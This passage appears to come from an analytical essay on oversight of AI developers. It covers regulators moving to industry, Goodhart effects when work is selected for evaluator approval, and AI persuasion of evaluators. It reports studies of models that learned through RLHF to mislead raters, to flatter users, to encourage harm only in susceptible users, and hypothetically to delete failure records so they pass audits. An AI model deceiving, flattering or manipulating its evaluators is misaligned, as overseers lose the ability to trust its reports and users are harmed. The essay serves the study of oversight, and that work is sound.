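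Before the financial crisis, the SEC let large investment banks use their own internal models to calculate their capital, the cushion that protects a bank against losses. In return, the SEC gained new powers to inspect the banks, but Kwak reports that it hardly used them. The arrangement made some sense because the banks knew their own holdings best, but an error in a bank's model could also distort the SEC's assessment of that bank.

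Companies can also gain by supplying too much information. The legal scholar Wendy Wagner called this "information capture" in 2010. American agencies generally have to consider the comments they receive on a proposed rule, so well-funded companies can submit more technical material than anyone else has time to check. If ten companies each send 300 pages, someone who can properly read 30 pages a day needs 100 working days to finish. An agency can divide the work among its staff, but a consumer group with one analyst can't, so the companies' claims may go unchallenged even if an official reads every page.

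Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, examined whether comments on AI policy fit this description. They counted the sources cited in 2,664 substantial comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information. Among comments of equal length, those from governments, universities, civil society groups and trade associations cited between 1.7 and 2.4 times as many sources as those from businesses. University comments cited research articles at about eight times the business rate. Businesses were not unusually likely to cite their own work. More than half of all self-citations came from 38 organisations, ten of which were businesses.

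Tran and colleagues conclude that there is little support for the idea that comments alone let industry capture AI regulators through information. This is evidence against one version of the worry, but a limited test of Wagner's. Flooding an agency depends on how much companies send, and comparing comments of equal length removes that difference. The researchers also left out reports attached to the comments, which would contain some of the volume. Trade associations cited legal and government sources more often than individual firms did, so companies may leave some of the detailed argument to the groups that represent them.

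Comments may also matter less than they appear to. In 2003 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which regulates American national banks, proposed to free those banks from more state laws. It received more than 2,700 letters, and Kwak notes that most of the individually written ones opposed the plan. The agency kept the central part anyway. The number of letters was a poor guide to who had influence. Tran and colleagues point out that AI companies can also reach officials through lobbying, the press and testimony to Congress.

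### Matt Clifford's two jobs

In September 2026 Matt Clifford briefly held senior posts at both a British public agency and a frontier AI developer. He chaired the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which spends public money on ambitious research. He had also advised the prime minister on AI and written the government's plan for the technology. *Matt Clifford quits ARIA* (Stan, 2026) reports that Anthropic hired him as managing director of international affairs, to deal with governments outside North America, and that he planned to remain ARIA's chair.

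Officials had already approved the arrangement when Anthropic's appointment of Clifford became public on 2 September. According to a letter from the science minister (McDonald, 2026), they learned of the plan on 31 July and agreed safeguards in August. Clifford would take no part in decisions that could benefit Anthropic, and would not let the company profit from what he learned at ARIA. On 4 September Chi Onwurah, who chairs the parliamentary committee on science, called the arrangement "a clear conflict of interest" in a letter (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026). She asked whether the government thought any conflicts were too serious to manage by keeping someone out of particular decisions.

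Clifford decided on 6 September to resign and announced it the next day. He said he didn't want his new role to distract from ARIA's work, but the Guardian reported that pressure from senior MPs had forced him out. Onwurah said questions remained, according to Times Higher Education's *Matt Clifford resigns as Aria chair over Anthropic role* (2026). McDonald agreed that Clifford would stay as chair until 6 November while the department looked for a successor. During that period, ARIA could not enter a partnership with Anthropic, Clifford had to avoid a wider range of decisions about the AI sector, and ARIA had to report to the department every two weeks on how it used the safeguards.

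Nothing public shows that Clifford favoured Anthropic. ARIA funds research and doesn't regulate AI companies, so he was not a regulator joining a company he regulated. But the case shows how little a rule about particular decisions can cover. Clifford would still know ARIA's plans even if he left the room when the board discussed Anthropic. Much of the research ARIA funds involves AI, so a decision that didn't mention Anthropic could still help or hurt the company. The safeguards also came too late to affect anything he did before officials learned of the job, though there is no sign that he did anything improper then.

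Anthropic probably valued him partly for his contacts and partly for his expertise, and no rule at ARIA could separate the two. Someone who knows how governments make AI policy can help a company comply with it, and may be just as useful if the company wants to change it. In his letter, McDonald wrote that officials had asked whether safeguards could sufficiently reduce the conflict. He did not name any conflict that would fail this test, which left Onwurah's question largely unanswered, but he did ask officials to look for ways to strengthen the process.

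Several American officials have also moved to AI developers. Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the US AI Safety Institute (CAISI's forerunner), joined Anthropic in 2025, after the institute had tested one of the company's models. Tarun Chhabra, who had worked on technology at the National Security Council under President Biden, joined Anthropic the same year. The Revolving Door Project, an advocacy group that campaigns against such moves, keeps a list of them in *Tracking the Revolving Door Between AI and Former Biden Officials* (Beaty, 2026). *What the AI Industry Gains from Hiring Former Biden Officials* (Dardari, 2026), written for the same group, argues that the industry uses these hires to obtain weak regulation and lucrative contracts.

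A list like this can show who moved and when, but not whether anyone was lenient beforehand, because it doesn't include officials who stayed or decisions about other companies for comparison. It also covers only one administration, so it can't show whether such moves have become more common. If CAISI published its test results with the names of the staff responsible, researchers could try for AI what Tabakovic and Wollmann did for patents.

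### Waiting periods, pay and rotation

Many governments require a cooling-off period, during which a former official may not take certain jobs or contact certain people. American federal law mainly restricts former employees' attempts to influence the officials they used to work with, as the Congressional Research Service's *Executive Branch Service and the “Revolving Door” in Cabinet Departments* explains. This makes former officials less useful as lobbyists for a while, but they can still take the job and advise colleagues who do the lobbying.

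A short waiting period does little to reduce the incentive to seek a well-paid job. An examiner who could earn $60,000 a year more at a law firm for ten years stands to gain $600,000. If the rules delay the move by one year, the examiner still gains $540,000. The delay would have a larger effect if the firm lost interest in the meantime, which is more likely if it wanted the examiner's contacts rather than technical skill.

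Officials do seem to care about limits on their later jobs. Kalmenovitz, Vij and Xiao (2023), in *Closing the Revolving Door*, analysed the pay records of 22 million federal employees, who face tighter limits once their salary passes a threshold. An unusually large number earned just below it, which suggests that some gave up pay to avoid the tighter limits. Wirsching, in *Sorting for K Street*, found the same pattern among congressional staff after a 2007 law barred the better-paid ones from contacting their former employers in Congress for a year after they left. Lobbying firms can also get around the rules by hiring former officials who don't register as lobbyists. d'Este, Draca and Fons-Rosen (2020), in *Shadow Lobbyists*, found that a firm's lobbying revenue rose by 10 to 20 percent when unregistered former congressional officials joined.

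ProMarket's *Closing the Revolving Door Comes With Tradeoffs* (2023) acknowledges the main argument against stricter rules, which is that able people may refuse to enter government if they can't use their experience afterwards. Tabakovic and Wollmann make the same point about their own results and add that the prospect of a good job may make examiners work harder. Kalmenovitz and colleagues' estimates suggest that the effect on recruitment is small. Drexel LeBow's summary, *Closing the Revolving Door*, reports that tighter limits would reduce the supply of government workers by only 0.14 percent, while removing all limits would make regulators almost 3 percent more lenient.

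Those estimates cover a very large workforce, but an agency that tests AI may depend on a few dozen specialists. Losing two of them could matter more than losing hundreds of clerks. Lucca and colleagues found that the best-educated bank regulators already left sooner than others. An agency could impose longer waits only on people who decide individual cases, and keep paying them during the wait. This would cost money but restrict recruits less than a permanent ban.

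Higher pay would reduce the attraction of outside jobs without restricting where anyone can work. But the patent office employs more than 8,000 examiners, so paying each an extra $60,000 would cost about $500 million a year. Many could not earn that much more elsewhere, so a selective raise would cost less. The pay gap can be far wider in AI. If a developer will pay a leading researcher $1 million a year, CAISI's entire budget would match that offer for ten people and leave nothing for computers.

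Rotation is meant to address the friendships that form on the job, which neither higher pay nor a waiting period prevents. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations resident inspectors at nuclear plants, where they see the same managers almost every day. It has traditionally limited each inspector to seven years at one plant. If a new inspector needs a year to learn the plant, learning takes up about a seventh of a seven-year posting but half of a two-year one. Commissions can reduce this loss by placing two inspectors at a plant and replacing them in different years, so that one always knows the equipment.

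Rotation is less effective against an outlook that the whole industry shares, since the next plant's managers may think like the last one's. It also does nothing to reduce an overseer's hope of an industry job. An AI evaluator who rotated from one developer to the next would bring detailed knowledge of a competitor's unreleased models. Developers could reasonably object to this, and might respond by showing every evaluator less.

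## What happens when work is selected for approval

An overseer who takes no bribes, wants no industry job and has all the facts will still make mistakes. If a developer keeps whatever the overseer approves and discards the rest, it will tend to keep work that benefited from those mistakes. Optimisation pressure is the repeated selection of actions, outputs or people by how well they win an overseer's approval.

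Selecting work for approval can reward the appearance of quality even when nobody intends it to. An evaluator might trust answers a little more when they contain citations, without realising it. The developer, also unaware of this, would train each new version of its model on the answers that scored well, and more of those would contain citations. After enough rounds, the model would cite something in almost every answer, whether or not the source supported the claim. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) describes a real case of this kind. A change to an AI system's instructions raised the score for its explanations from 23.1 to 80.0 percent because the system copied the expected vocabulary, but the system became no more precise at identifying defects.

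### Goodhart's law

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart, writing about British monetary policy, observed that statistical patterns tend to break down once policymakers rely on them to control the economy. People now usually quote a later version, that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target. The social scientist Donald Campbell argued that the more decisions depend on a social indicator, the more pressure there is to corrupt it.

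Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, separate four effects that go by this name. Answer length, an example from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), helps to illustrate them:

- Regressional: a high score partly reflects luck, so the winner is usually worse than its score suggests.
- Extremal: the link between score and quality holds only in the range people have observed. Longer answers may be better up to a page, but a model that learns to write longer answers may produce ten pages.
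- Causal: the score and the quality have a common cause. Well-informed answers tend to be longer, but padding a poor answer doesn't make it better informed.
- Adversarial: someone with other aims learns how the overseer scores answers and exploits it.

Only the adversarial effect requires a person or system with its own aims. The regressional effect is the mildest, but no overseer can avoid it because every measurement contains some error.

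### The best of a thousand

Suppose a developer makes 1,000 versions of a model and keeps the one that an evaluator scores highest. Each score is the version's true value plus an error. Value and error are independent, and each follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The evaluator isn't biased towards any version, and if it scored the same version many times, the average score would be close to the true value.

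Variances add, so the scores have a variance of 2 and a standard deviation of about 1.41. The highest of 1,000 normal draws is on average 3.24 standard deviations above the mean, which gives a winning score of about 4.6. Since value and error vary equally, on average half of the winning score, about 2.3, is true value and the rest is error.

This is still a good result for the developer, because a value of 2.3 is higher than that of about 99 percent of the versions. But it is dangerous for the developer to believe the score. If a model needs a true value of 3 to be safe, the winner has only about a one in six chance of being safe, even though it scored 4.6.

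A more accurate evaluator increases the share of the winning score that comes from value. If the error has a standard deviation of e, that share is on average 1/(1 + e²).

| Standard deviation of the error | Average winning score | Value | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.2 | 3.2 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 3.6 | 2.9 | 0.7 |
| 1 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| 2 | 7.2 | 1.4 | 5.8 |
| 3 | 10.2 | 1.0 | 9.2 |

Halving the error from 1 to 0.5 raises the winner's value from 2.3 to 2.9. To get the same gain with the less accurate evaluator, the developer would have to make about 30,000 versions instead of 1,000. The table also shows that the least accurate evaluator gives its winner the highest score, so a developer that compared evaluators by their winners' scores would choose the worst one.

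An error that is the same for every version does not change which one is selected, because the ranking stays the same. It can still do harm when the work must also reach a fixed passing score. An evaluator who adds two points to every score will still pick the best version, but may pass it when it should fail.

The corrections above assume that evaluators know how accurate they are. *How much do you believe your results?* (Neyman, 2023) considers someone reading thousands of medical trials without knowing how noisy each one is. An extremely good result then mostly suggests that the trial was noisy. Under one set of assumptions, the estimate of true quality peaks at only 0.57, for a measured result of about 2.8, and falls for higher results. An evaluator who sees a surprisingly good score has a similar reason to check the test before trusting the score.

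### Rare but enormous errors

When errors are normally distributed, selecting from more versions always yields more value, but the gains shrink. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) gives the standard result that the highest of N normal draws is, on average, at most √(2 ln N) standard deviations above the mean. In the example, going from 1,000 versions to a million raises the winner's value only from 2.3 to 3.4.

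The result is very different if the errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme errors are rare but much more common than under a bell curve. Suppose the chance of an error larger than x is 1/x², for any x above 1. Eight errors in nine are then between 1 and 3, so the evaluator would seem fairly consistent in everyday use. But about one error in 900 is larger than 30, and no version has a true value close to that. The highest-scoring of 1,000 versions is almost always the one the evaluator overrated most. Its score is typically around 38, but its true value averages less than 0.1, which is hardly better than a version chosen at random. The developer would have done better to make only ten versions, because the highest-scoring of ten has a true value averaging more than half a point.

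Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved a general version of this. If the error is independent of value and its tail is sufficiently heavier than value's, then as the required score rises, the expected value of the candidates that meet it falls back to the average. If the error's tail is light enough and value has no upper limit, their expected value rises without limit. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, found that when error has the thicker tail, higher scores go with lower value among the very top candidates.

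So the kind of errors overseers make matters. Kwa and colleagues examined two reward models, which are AI systems trained to predict how people would score an answer. The models' scores mostly looked light-tailed, which suggests that their errors were too. Human evaluators might be less predictable. Someone who reads a model's logs may judge them well for years and then give a perfect score to a model that has deleted every record of its failures.

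This example also breaks the assumption that error is independent of value, because a model that deletes its records is both worse and easier to overrate. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, studied what happens when the two are linked. In the normal case, value's average share of a high score is

(a + c) / (a + b + 2c),

where a is the variance of value, b the variance of the error and c their covariance, which is negative if the evaluator tends to overrate bad versions. If value varies more than error does, this share is always positive, so selection still helps. If error varies more, the share can be negative. For example, let the error have a standard deviation of 2 and a correlation of −0.6 with value. The best of 1,000 then scores about 5.2 and has an average value of −0.4, so the developer would do better to pick a version at random.

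This is probably a more realistic danger for AI oversight than independent heavy-tailed errors, because the skills a model needs to deceive users would also help it deceive an evaluator.

### Many attempts at a slow-moving target

The more changes a developer tests, the more likely it is that a harmful one will be accepted by chance. Suppose a change makes a model worse by 1 point, and the evaluator's measurement has a normal error with a standard deviation of 1. The change looks like an improvement only if the error is greater than 1, which happens 16 percent of the time. But if the developer tries ten such changes, the chance that at least one is accepted is 82 percent. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) gives the average error among the accepted changes as about 1.53. An accepted change that made the model 1 point worse therefore appears, on average, to have improved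 it by 0.53 points, and the developer builds the next version on it.

Retesting the accepted change on new questions would usually expose it, because the luck would not repeat. Reusing the old questions would not if those questions had favoured the change. It also matters whether the evaluator knows about the failed attempts. *Strategic Sample Selection* (Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2018) shows that selection an evaluator expects can make evidence more or less accurate, depending on how the data vary. If the noise is normally distributed, the evidence becomes more accurate. An evaluator who sees one result and doesn't know that the developer discarded nine others can't adjust for the selection.

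Scoring each attempt makes the search far more efficient. Suppose an evaluator unknowingly responds to twenty features of a report, such as its length and tone, and each can take one of two forms, which gives about a million combinations. A writer who submitted combinations at random and learned only whether each was the best would need about a million attempts to find it. A writer who received a score each time could submit one report, change one feature at a time and know the best combination after 21 attempts, provided that the scores were consistent and the features didn't interact. The writer would not need to understand why any of the changes worked.

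Overseers also change their standards more slowly than developers change their work. If an agency revises its test protocol once a year and a developer runs the test every day, the developer gets 365 attempts to pass the same version.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* gives some idea of what sustained optimisation for approval does. The researchers used one AI model as a stand-in for the true judge and trained others to imitate its scores. As they optimised answers for the imitating models' scores, the stand-in's scores rose at first and then fell. Errors that were normally distributed and independent of the true score would not produce such a fall. The paper attributes it mainly to the extremal effect, in which the answers become unlike any that the imitating models were trained on.

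The paper also estimates how much fresh judgements collected during the process would help. Under some simplifying assumptions, the benefit grows with the logarithm of the number of rounds, so going from one round to ten helps as much as going from ten to a hundred. Fresh judgements reduce the damage from unfamiliar answers but not from ordinary luck. *Whether or Where?* (2026) suggests comparing scores with true quality on a sample of candidates to find the point at which choosing from more candidates would backfire. This requires someone who can establish the true quality, which is often the hard part in AI safety.

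### Lenient auditors and agreeable inspectors

A company that hires its own auditor can apply the same pressure to auditors. Suppose a model deceives users in 2.3 percent of test conversations, the limit is 2 percent, and twenty firms are qualified to do the audit. All are honest, but they read borderline conversations differently, so their results vary around 2.3 percent with a standard deviation of 0.3 points. A randomly chosen firm would have a 16 percent chance of passing the model. If the developer asks all twenty for a preliminary opinion, there is a 97 percent chance that at least one would pass it, and the most lenient result averages about 1.7 percent.

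Even without asking in advance, the developer can replace any auditor that fails its model and keep the first one that passes it. This gives it an even chance of finding one within four years. Each time, its managers may believe they are leaving a slow or unreasonable firm.

An auditor that fears losing a client has a reason to change its judgement, but no auditor in this example does so. A code of ethics would have no effect, because all twenty firms already comply with it. In Gujarat, some of the same auditors reported more truthfully under the experimental system than under the old one, so incentives mattered a great deal there. But selection could still add to their effect wherever plants or developers choose their own inspectors. Assigning inspectors at random counters both the incentives and the selection.

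Promotion can have a similar effect inside an agency. Suppose half of its new inspectors are strict, half are agreeable, and all are honest. The agreeable ones finish on time and attract fewer complaints from companies, so at each level they have a 30 percent chance of promotion, compared with 20 percent for the strict ones. After four promotions, about five in six of the senior staff are agreeable. They then decide whom to promote next, and may see their own agreeableness as good judgement. The agency has become more lenient without any inspector changing how they work, and its managers may have wanted only punctual reports.

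Selection can also favour strictness when its results are easy to see, as may have happened with the SEC lawyers whom defence firms hired. But a defect that a lenient inspector missed may come to light only years later, after the inspector has been promoted. An agency could partly correct for this delay by having someone else recheck a random sample of each inspector's old cases and using the results in promotion decisions.

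### Human values outside familiar conditions

In the examples so far, the work has a true value and the overseer measures it imperfectly. Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI risk, raised a deeper worry in *Two Neglected Problems in Human-AI Safety* (2018), which is that people's judgements of what is valuable may fail as well. The argument has four premises:

1. Machine-learning systems often fail on inputs unlike those they trained on, and on inputs that someone has designed to fool them.
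2. Human values also developed in a limited range of conditions, so they probably give poor answers outside it.
3. Advanced AI could take people outside that range by giving them great power very quickly, or by offering them entertainments they can't resist and moral arguments that are wrong but extremely persuasive.
4. It could do this even if it were aligned, meaning that it tried to do what its users wanted.

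Dai concludes that a well-meant AI could corrupt the values it was supposed to serve. While trying to learn what people most want, it might in effect search for cases where their judgement fails. This is the best-of-a-thousand problem again, with a person's reaction as the score.

One of Dai's examples makes the second premise easier to assess. In it, a computer game accidentally evolves creatures that seem conscious. Is it acceptable to switch the game off? Does the answer change if the player saves it first but never plans to resume it, or if an identical copy is running elsewhere? Most people have almost no intuitions about these questions, though they have strong ones about killing. Issawiki's *Human safety problem* tentatively compares a more familiar problem, drug addiction in people, to AI systems finding ways to earn reward without doing their task.

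Dai's other neglected problem is that people could use their own AI systems to deliberately manipulate other people's values. An attacker can easily measure success by checking whether the target has started to behave as intended. A defender has to distinguish manipulation from useful information, and nobody knows how to specify that difference well enough to train a system on it.

One objection in the discussion that followed was that people, unlike these machines, can check intuition against explicit reasoning and feel confused when the two disagree. Reasoning has also coped well with conditions very different from those in which humans evolved. Dai agreed that this safeguard often protects people from one another, but replied that intuition and reasoning can fail in the same direction, as when people reason their way to what they already want to believe. Cults and conspiracy theories show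 that even human persuaders can get past both. An AI system could try far more arguments than any cult leader, so the safeguard might fail against it.

Another critic argued that an aligned AI would avoid the problem. If its users thought it wrong to corrupt people's values, the AI would try not to do so, and a very intelligent system would notice the danger before they did. Dai answered that some users won't care about the danger, and their systems may not either. Even a careful system might need its user to settle a choice, and explaining the choice might change the user's values. The system would have to be cautious enough to avoid causing that harm without being so cautious that it did very little.

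The same critic asked how a person's values could be wrong, since there seems to be nothing to compare them with except themselves. Dai had no formal answer, but thought some values are less arbitrary than others. A value that someone has held since childhood and can defend on reflection has a better claim to guide an AI than a nearly random reaction to a situation nobody has met before. The argument seems to need no more than this, because gamblers can regret what they did at the table without a theory of value. The gambling example also answers a related objection, that people who can recognise such failures must be immune to them, because recognising a mistake afterwards is much easier than resisting it at the time.

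The move from the first premise to the second is probably the weakest step. Human judgement seems to fail less easily than image classifiers, which can fail after changes too small for a person to notice. Dai's conclusion requires only that human judgement fails in some cases and that a strong enough search would find them, but how soon this becomes dangerous depends on how rare those cases are.

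Rohin Shah, who summarised the argument for the Alignment Newsletter, agreed that the problem was real and neglected but disagreed about the remedy. Dai had suggested that AI systems might learn from idealised people living in safe, familiar surroundings, out of reach of manipulation. Shah would often rather trust real people with something at stake than idealised ones reasoning from a distance. He hoped instead that training could rid AI supervisors of these weaknesses. Training can prepare supervisors for failures already seen, much as pilots practise engine failures, but a search through millions of arguments could find new failures. An agency could also select supervisors by testing how well they resist persuasion, but the top scorers would on average be less resistant than their scores suggested.

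## AI systems that persuade and flatter the people who judge them

An AI system can influence an evaluator by arguing well during a test. Developers also train models partly on people's approval, which can teach a model what people like to hear and may give it an advantage before the test begins. Wei Dai worried that future systems would find arguments that are wrong but extremely persuasive. Since 2025, researchers have measured how far existing systems can change people's minds, but hardly any of their subjects were overseers.

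### Nine minutes with a chatbot

The largest of these studies, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), had 76,977 participants, all adults in the UK. They rated their agreement with a political statement, discussed it by text with one of 19 AI models instructed to argue for one side, and then rated their agreement again. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average. The most persuasive standard model, a March 2025 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o, shifted opinion by about 12 points on a 100-point scale, compared with a group that had no such conversation. A month after people talked to an earlier version, 36 to 42 percent of its effect remained.

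Giving a model personal information about the participant added less than a point to its persuasive effect. Telling it to concentrate on facts and evidence added more, but made it less accurate. Under that instruction, 62 percent of the March 2025 model's claims were accurate, compared with 78 percent under other instructions. The false claims don't seem to be what persuaded people, because one model was no more persuasive when the researchers told it to make things up. Accuracy may fall because a model that produces as many claims as it can runs out of true ones.

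The researchers also trained a second model to predict which of at least a dozen draft replies would be most persuasive, and sent only that one. This raised a small open model's persuasive effect from about 6 points to 9, roughly level with the earlier GPT-4o.

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared newer models with people who had good reason to win, including debaters and canvassers. The debaters, four of them world champions, chose the issues, had about eight hours of paid research time and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The canvassers came from a British fundraising firm and had typically held about 10,000 canvassing conversations in their careers.

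| Human persuaders | Average shift they achieved (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after practising against the AI | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The AI's main advantage was speed. It wrote 294 words per reply in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, but when the researchers held it to human length and typing speed, it made about 12 and lost its lead over the coached debaters. Participants were very poor at spotting false claims. Whether they thought their partner had lied had almost no relation to how much of what they heard was false.

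### Ordinary use and the evaluator's interview

Few people argue about policy with a chatbot unless someone pays them to. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested persuasion in more ordinary use by recruiting 3,160 American voters to use a chatbot they had built. After a month, the chatbot began to argue against some users' views on universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, but only when a conversation offered a natural opening. Eight weeks of this moved their views by 0.034 standard deviations. A single open argument moved another group's views by 0.36, about ten times as much. Two-fifths of the users with the secretly persuasive chatbot never came across the topic.

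In *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, Tadepalli (2026) argues that AI persuasion's success in experiments has not carried over to the real world, because there is no evidence of its effects even though anyone can now use these systems. That may be right about elections, but oversight removes the main obstacle that Velez and colleagues found, which was that their chatbot had few chances to bring up basic income. An evaluator who asks a model to explain a suspicious answer gives it a chance to persuade them, because they have to read its reply.

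A side experiment by Velez and colleagues is closer to this situation. They paid people to discuss social media with the chatbot. For some of them, the chatbot had secret instructions to present social media favourably. Those people's views shifted by 0.168 standard deviations, five times the effect of eight weeks of hints about basic income.

Changing an evaluator's mind is not always harmful. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which deceives them. An evaluator who withdraws a flag because the model pointed to a real instruction in the log has done the job properly. The political experiments show how far people's views moved but not whether they moved towards the truth. The rate at which judges accept wrong answers is a more useful measure for oversight.

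### How ratings can reward seeming right

A common training method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), rewards a model for answers that a reward model predicts people will rate highly. Right answers will usually score better than wrong ones if raters can check them, but a wrong answer that looks right will score just as well if they can't.

Suppose a model knows the answers to half of the questions it gets, and raters always approve of right answers. On the other half it can bluff or admit that it doesn't know. If raters catch 20 percent of bluffs and approve of 50 percent of admissions, a model that bluffs wins approval for 90 percent of its answers (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8), while one that admits ignorance wins approval for 75 percent. Training will favour bluffing as long as raters catch fewer than half of the bluffs. This can happen even if nobody wants a dishonest model and the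 model has no aims of its own.

*Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports that training on ratings raised the share of answers with a perfect score to more than 80 percent. But in one set of tests, the training also produced more empty rhetoric, vague wording, unverified claims and paltering, which means misleading people with true statements.

Flattery, which researchers call sycophancy, is another way to win approval without being right. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. The company began to withdraw it three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company had started using ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an extra training signal. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened the main training signal, which had limited flattery.

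A few expert testers warned OpenAI that the model felt slightly off, but the automated test results looked good and the users who tried the update liked it. The company followed the users' response and released the update, a decision it later called wrong. None of its release checks tested specifically for flattery. Testing whether users like a model can't replace such a check, because users will like a model that flatters them well.

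OpenAI promised to add tests for flattery and to let concerns about behaviour, including deception, block a release even when other results look good. Its decision in September 2026 to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra, partly because of deception, is consistent with that promise.

Later measurements show no simple trend. *The Granularity Gap* (2026) found that the average flattery score of Google's Gemini models rose from 1.43 in generation 2.0 to 1.83 in generation 2.5, then fell to 1.48 in generation 3.0. Gubailovsky's Russian article *ИИ-модели больше не выдумывают ссылки, но льстят всё больше* reports that Stanford researchers checked language models for weaknesses described earlier and found that almost half had disappeared, on average 16 months after they were first described. Agreeing with the user was one of three weaknesses that had grown.

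Ratings may not be the main cause of flattery in every model. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) tested a small open model at different stages of its training by giving it posts from people whom an online community had judged to be in the wrong. The share of replies that validated the writer rose from 5 to 62 percent when the model learned to imitate example answers, then fell to 52 percent when it was trained on preferences. But if the examples were answers that people had liked, approval could have contributed to the earlier rise.

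Flattery also seems to harm individual decisions less than most experts expected. Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, studied how AI advice affected 1,500 people across 30 kinds of decision. The AI flattered them and favoured points that supported their initial leanings. On average, the advice still moved them away from those leanings, because the information in it outweighed the flattery. Making the AI more flattering reduced this effect.

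### Earlier experiments on misled raters

In 2024 two research teams tested whether training models to win people's approval teaches them to mislead those people. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained small models to answer questions about long passages and to write computer programs. They hired 35 experienced readers to judge the answers and ten students who could code to judge the programs, and paid both groups more for correct judgements. The readers had three minutes per answer, and the students had ten minutes per program.

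Training hardly improved the models' accuracy, but it raised the judges' approval by 6 to 14 percentage points. The share of wrong answers that judges accepted rose from 41 to 65 percent in one version of the reading task, from 47 to 70 percent in another, and from 30 to 48 percent for the programs. The trained models invented more convincing evidence and wrote programs that were harder to read but passed the simple tests the judges tried.

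These results have a serious flaw. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found that the training software cut the passages so short that in about 87 percent of cases the model couldn't have worked out the answer. The model that scored its answers wasn't given the passage at all. A model trained this way has no way to learn to answer correctly, though it can learn to sound right. When they corrected the setup for one version of the reading task and switched to a newer model, training raised accuracy from 49 to 72 percent.

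Chandna and colleagues didn't repeat the tests with human judges. They also didn't retrain the programming model, for which the software had cut off about a third of the problems. They still think that training on feedback creates an incentive to mislead people. The original experiment is weak evidence about ordinary training, but it may be a fair guide to what happens when neither a model nor its raters can answer a question. Developers will probably face more such questions as models take on harder work.

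Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained models on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024). In one therapy-like setting, only 2 percent of these users rewarded the model for encouraging harmful behaviour. The model learned to recognise those users and encouraged harmful behaviour only in them, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. Standard tests for flattery didn't detect the change.

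Because the users were simulated, this shows what such training can produce but not how often it happens in practice. It also suggests that an average over many users can hide a fault that affects very few. The model normally has no information about a paid rater who only scores its answers, but an evaluator who questions it at length reveals much more about themselves, especially if the model has access to earlier sessions.

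### How overseers differ from the public

The 2026 persuasion contest used experts as persuaders and members of the public as their targets. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) notes that earlier research had mostly covered public policy and relied on Western participants. The judges that Wen and colleagues hired are the closest to overseers, since they had relevant skills and earned more for accuracy, though none of them had to defend a certificate a year later.

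Expertise probably gives overseers some protection. In the 2026 contest, AI's lead over human persuaders was 5.4 points among people who knew the issue fairly well and 7.0 points among those who knew less. These figures compare AI with human persuaders, so they don't show how far the knowledgeable people moved in total. Evaluators may also have less protection if they know less about a new model than many voters know about taxes.

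Accountability should help too, because overseers have to give reasons that others can check. It also encourages them to argue with the AI. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which an AI argued with people about matters such as the best time of day to exercise. Some believed it was a person. Those who knew it was an AI argued less, apparently because they thought its position couldn't change, and it persuaded them more. Evaluators should be less prone to this, since challenging the model is part of their job.

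Evaluators can also check many explanations against a log, which nobody can do with an opinion about taxes. Borderline cases are harder to check because they depend on judgement. The stricter evaluator in the earlier example counted 20 of the 40 borderline conversations as deceptive. In the 2026 contest, 48 percent of people who initially opposed the AI's position ended up supporting it. If the model's explanations persuaded the evaluator at the same rate, the evaluator would still count about ten of those 20 conversations as deceptive.

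The model's score would then fall from 3.5 percent to 2.5 percent, still above the 2 percent limit. With eight plainly deceptive conversations instead of 15, the score would fall from 2.8 to 1.8 percent and the model would pass. Persuasion of this strength could therefore change the result for a model near the limit, but not for a very deceptive one.

Years of exposure probably make overseers more vulnerable, even though the effect of one conversation fades. When Hackenburg and colleagues recontacted participants in the 2026 contest after five to ten months, AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9. But an evaluator who questions the same developer's models every month has a new conversation before the last one's effect wears off. Velez and colleagues saw no clear build-up over eight weeks, though the topic came up only two or three times for the average user.

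Most of these experiments measured opinions, but signing a certificate is an action, so it is harder to say how the results apply to a formal decision. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) found that AI could get people to sign real petitions and donate money, but its effects on attitudes did not predict its effects on behaviour. A 12-point shift in opinion could therefore go with a larger or smaller change in how often an evaluator would sign.

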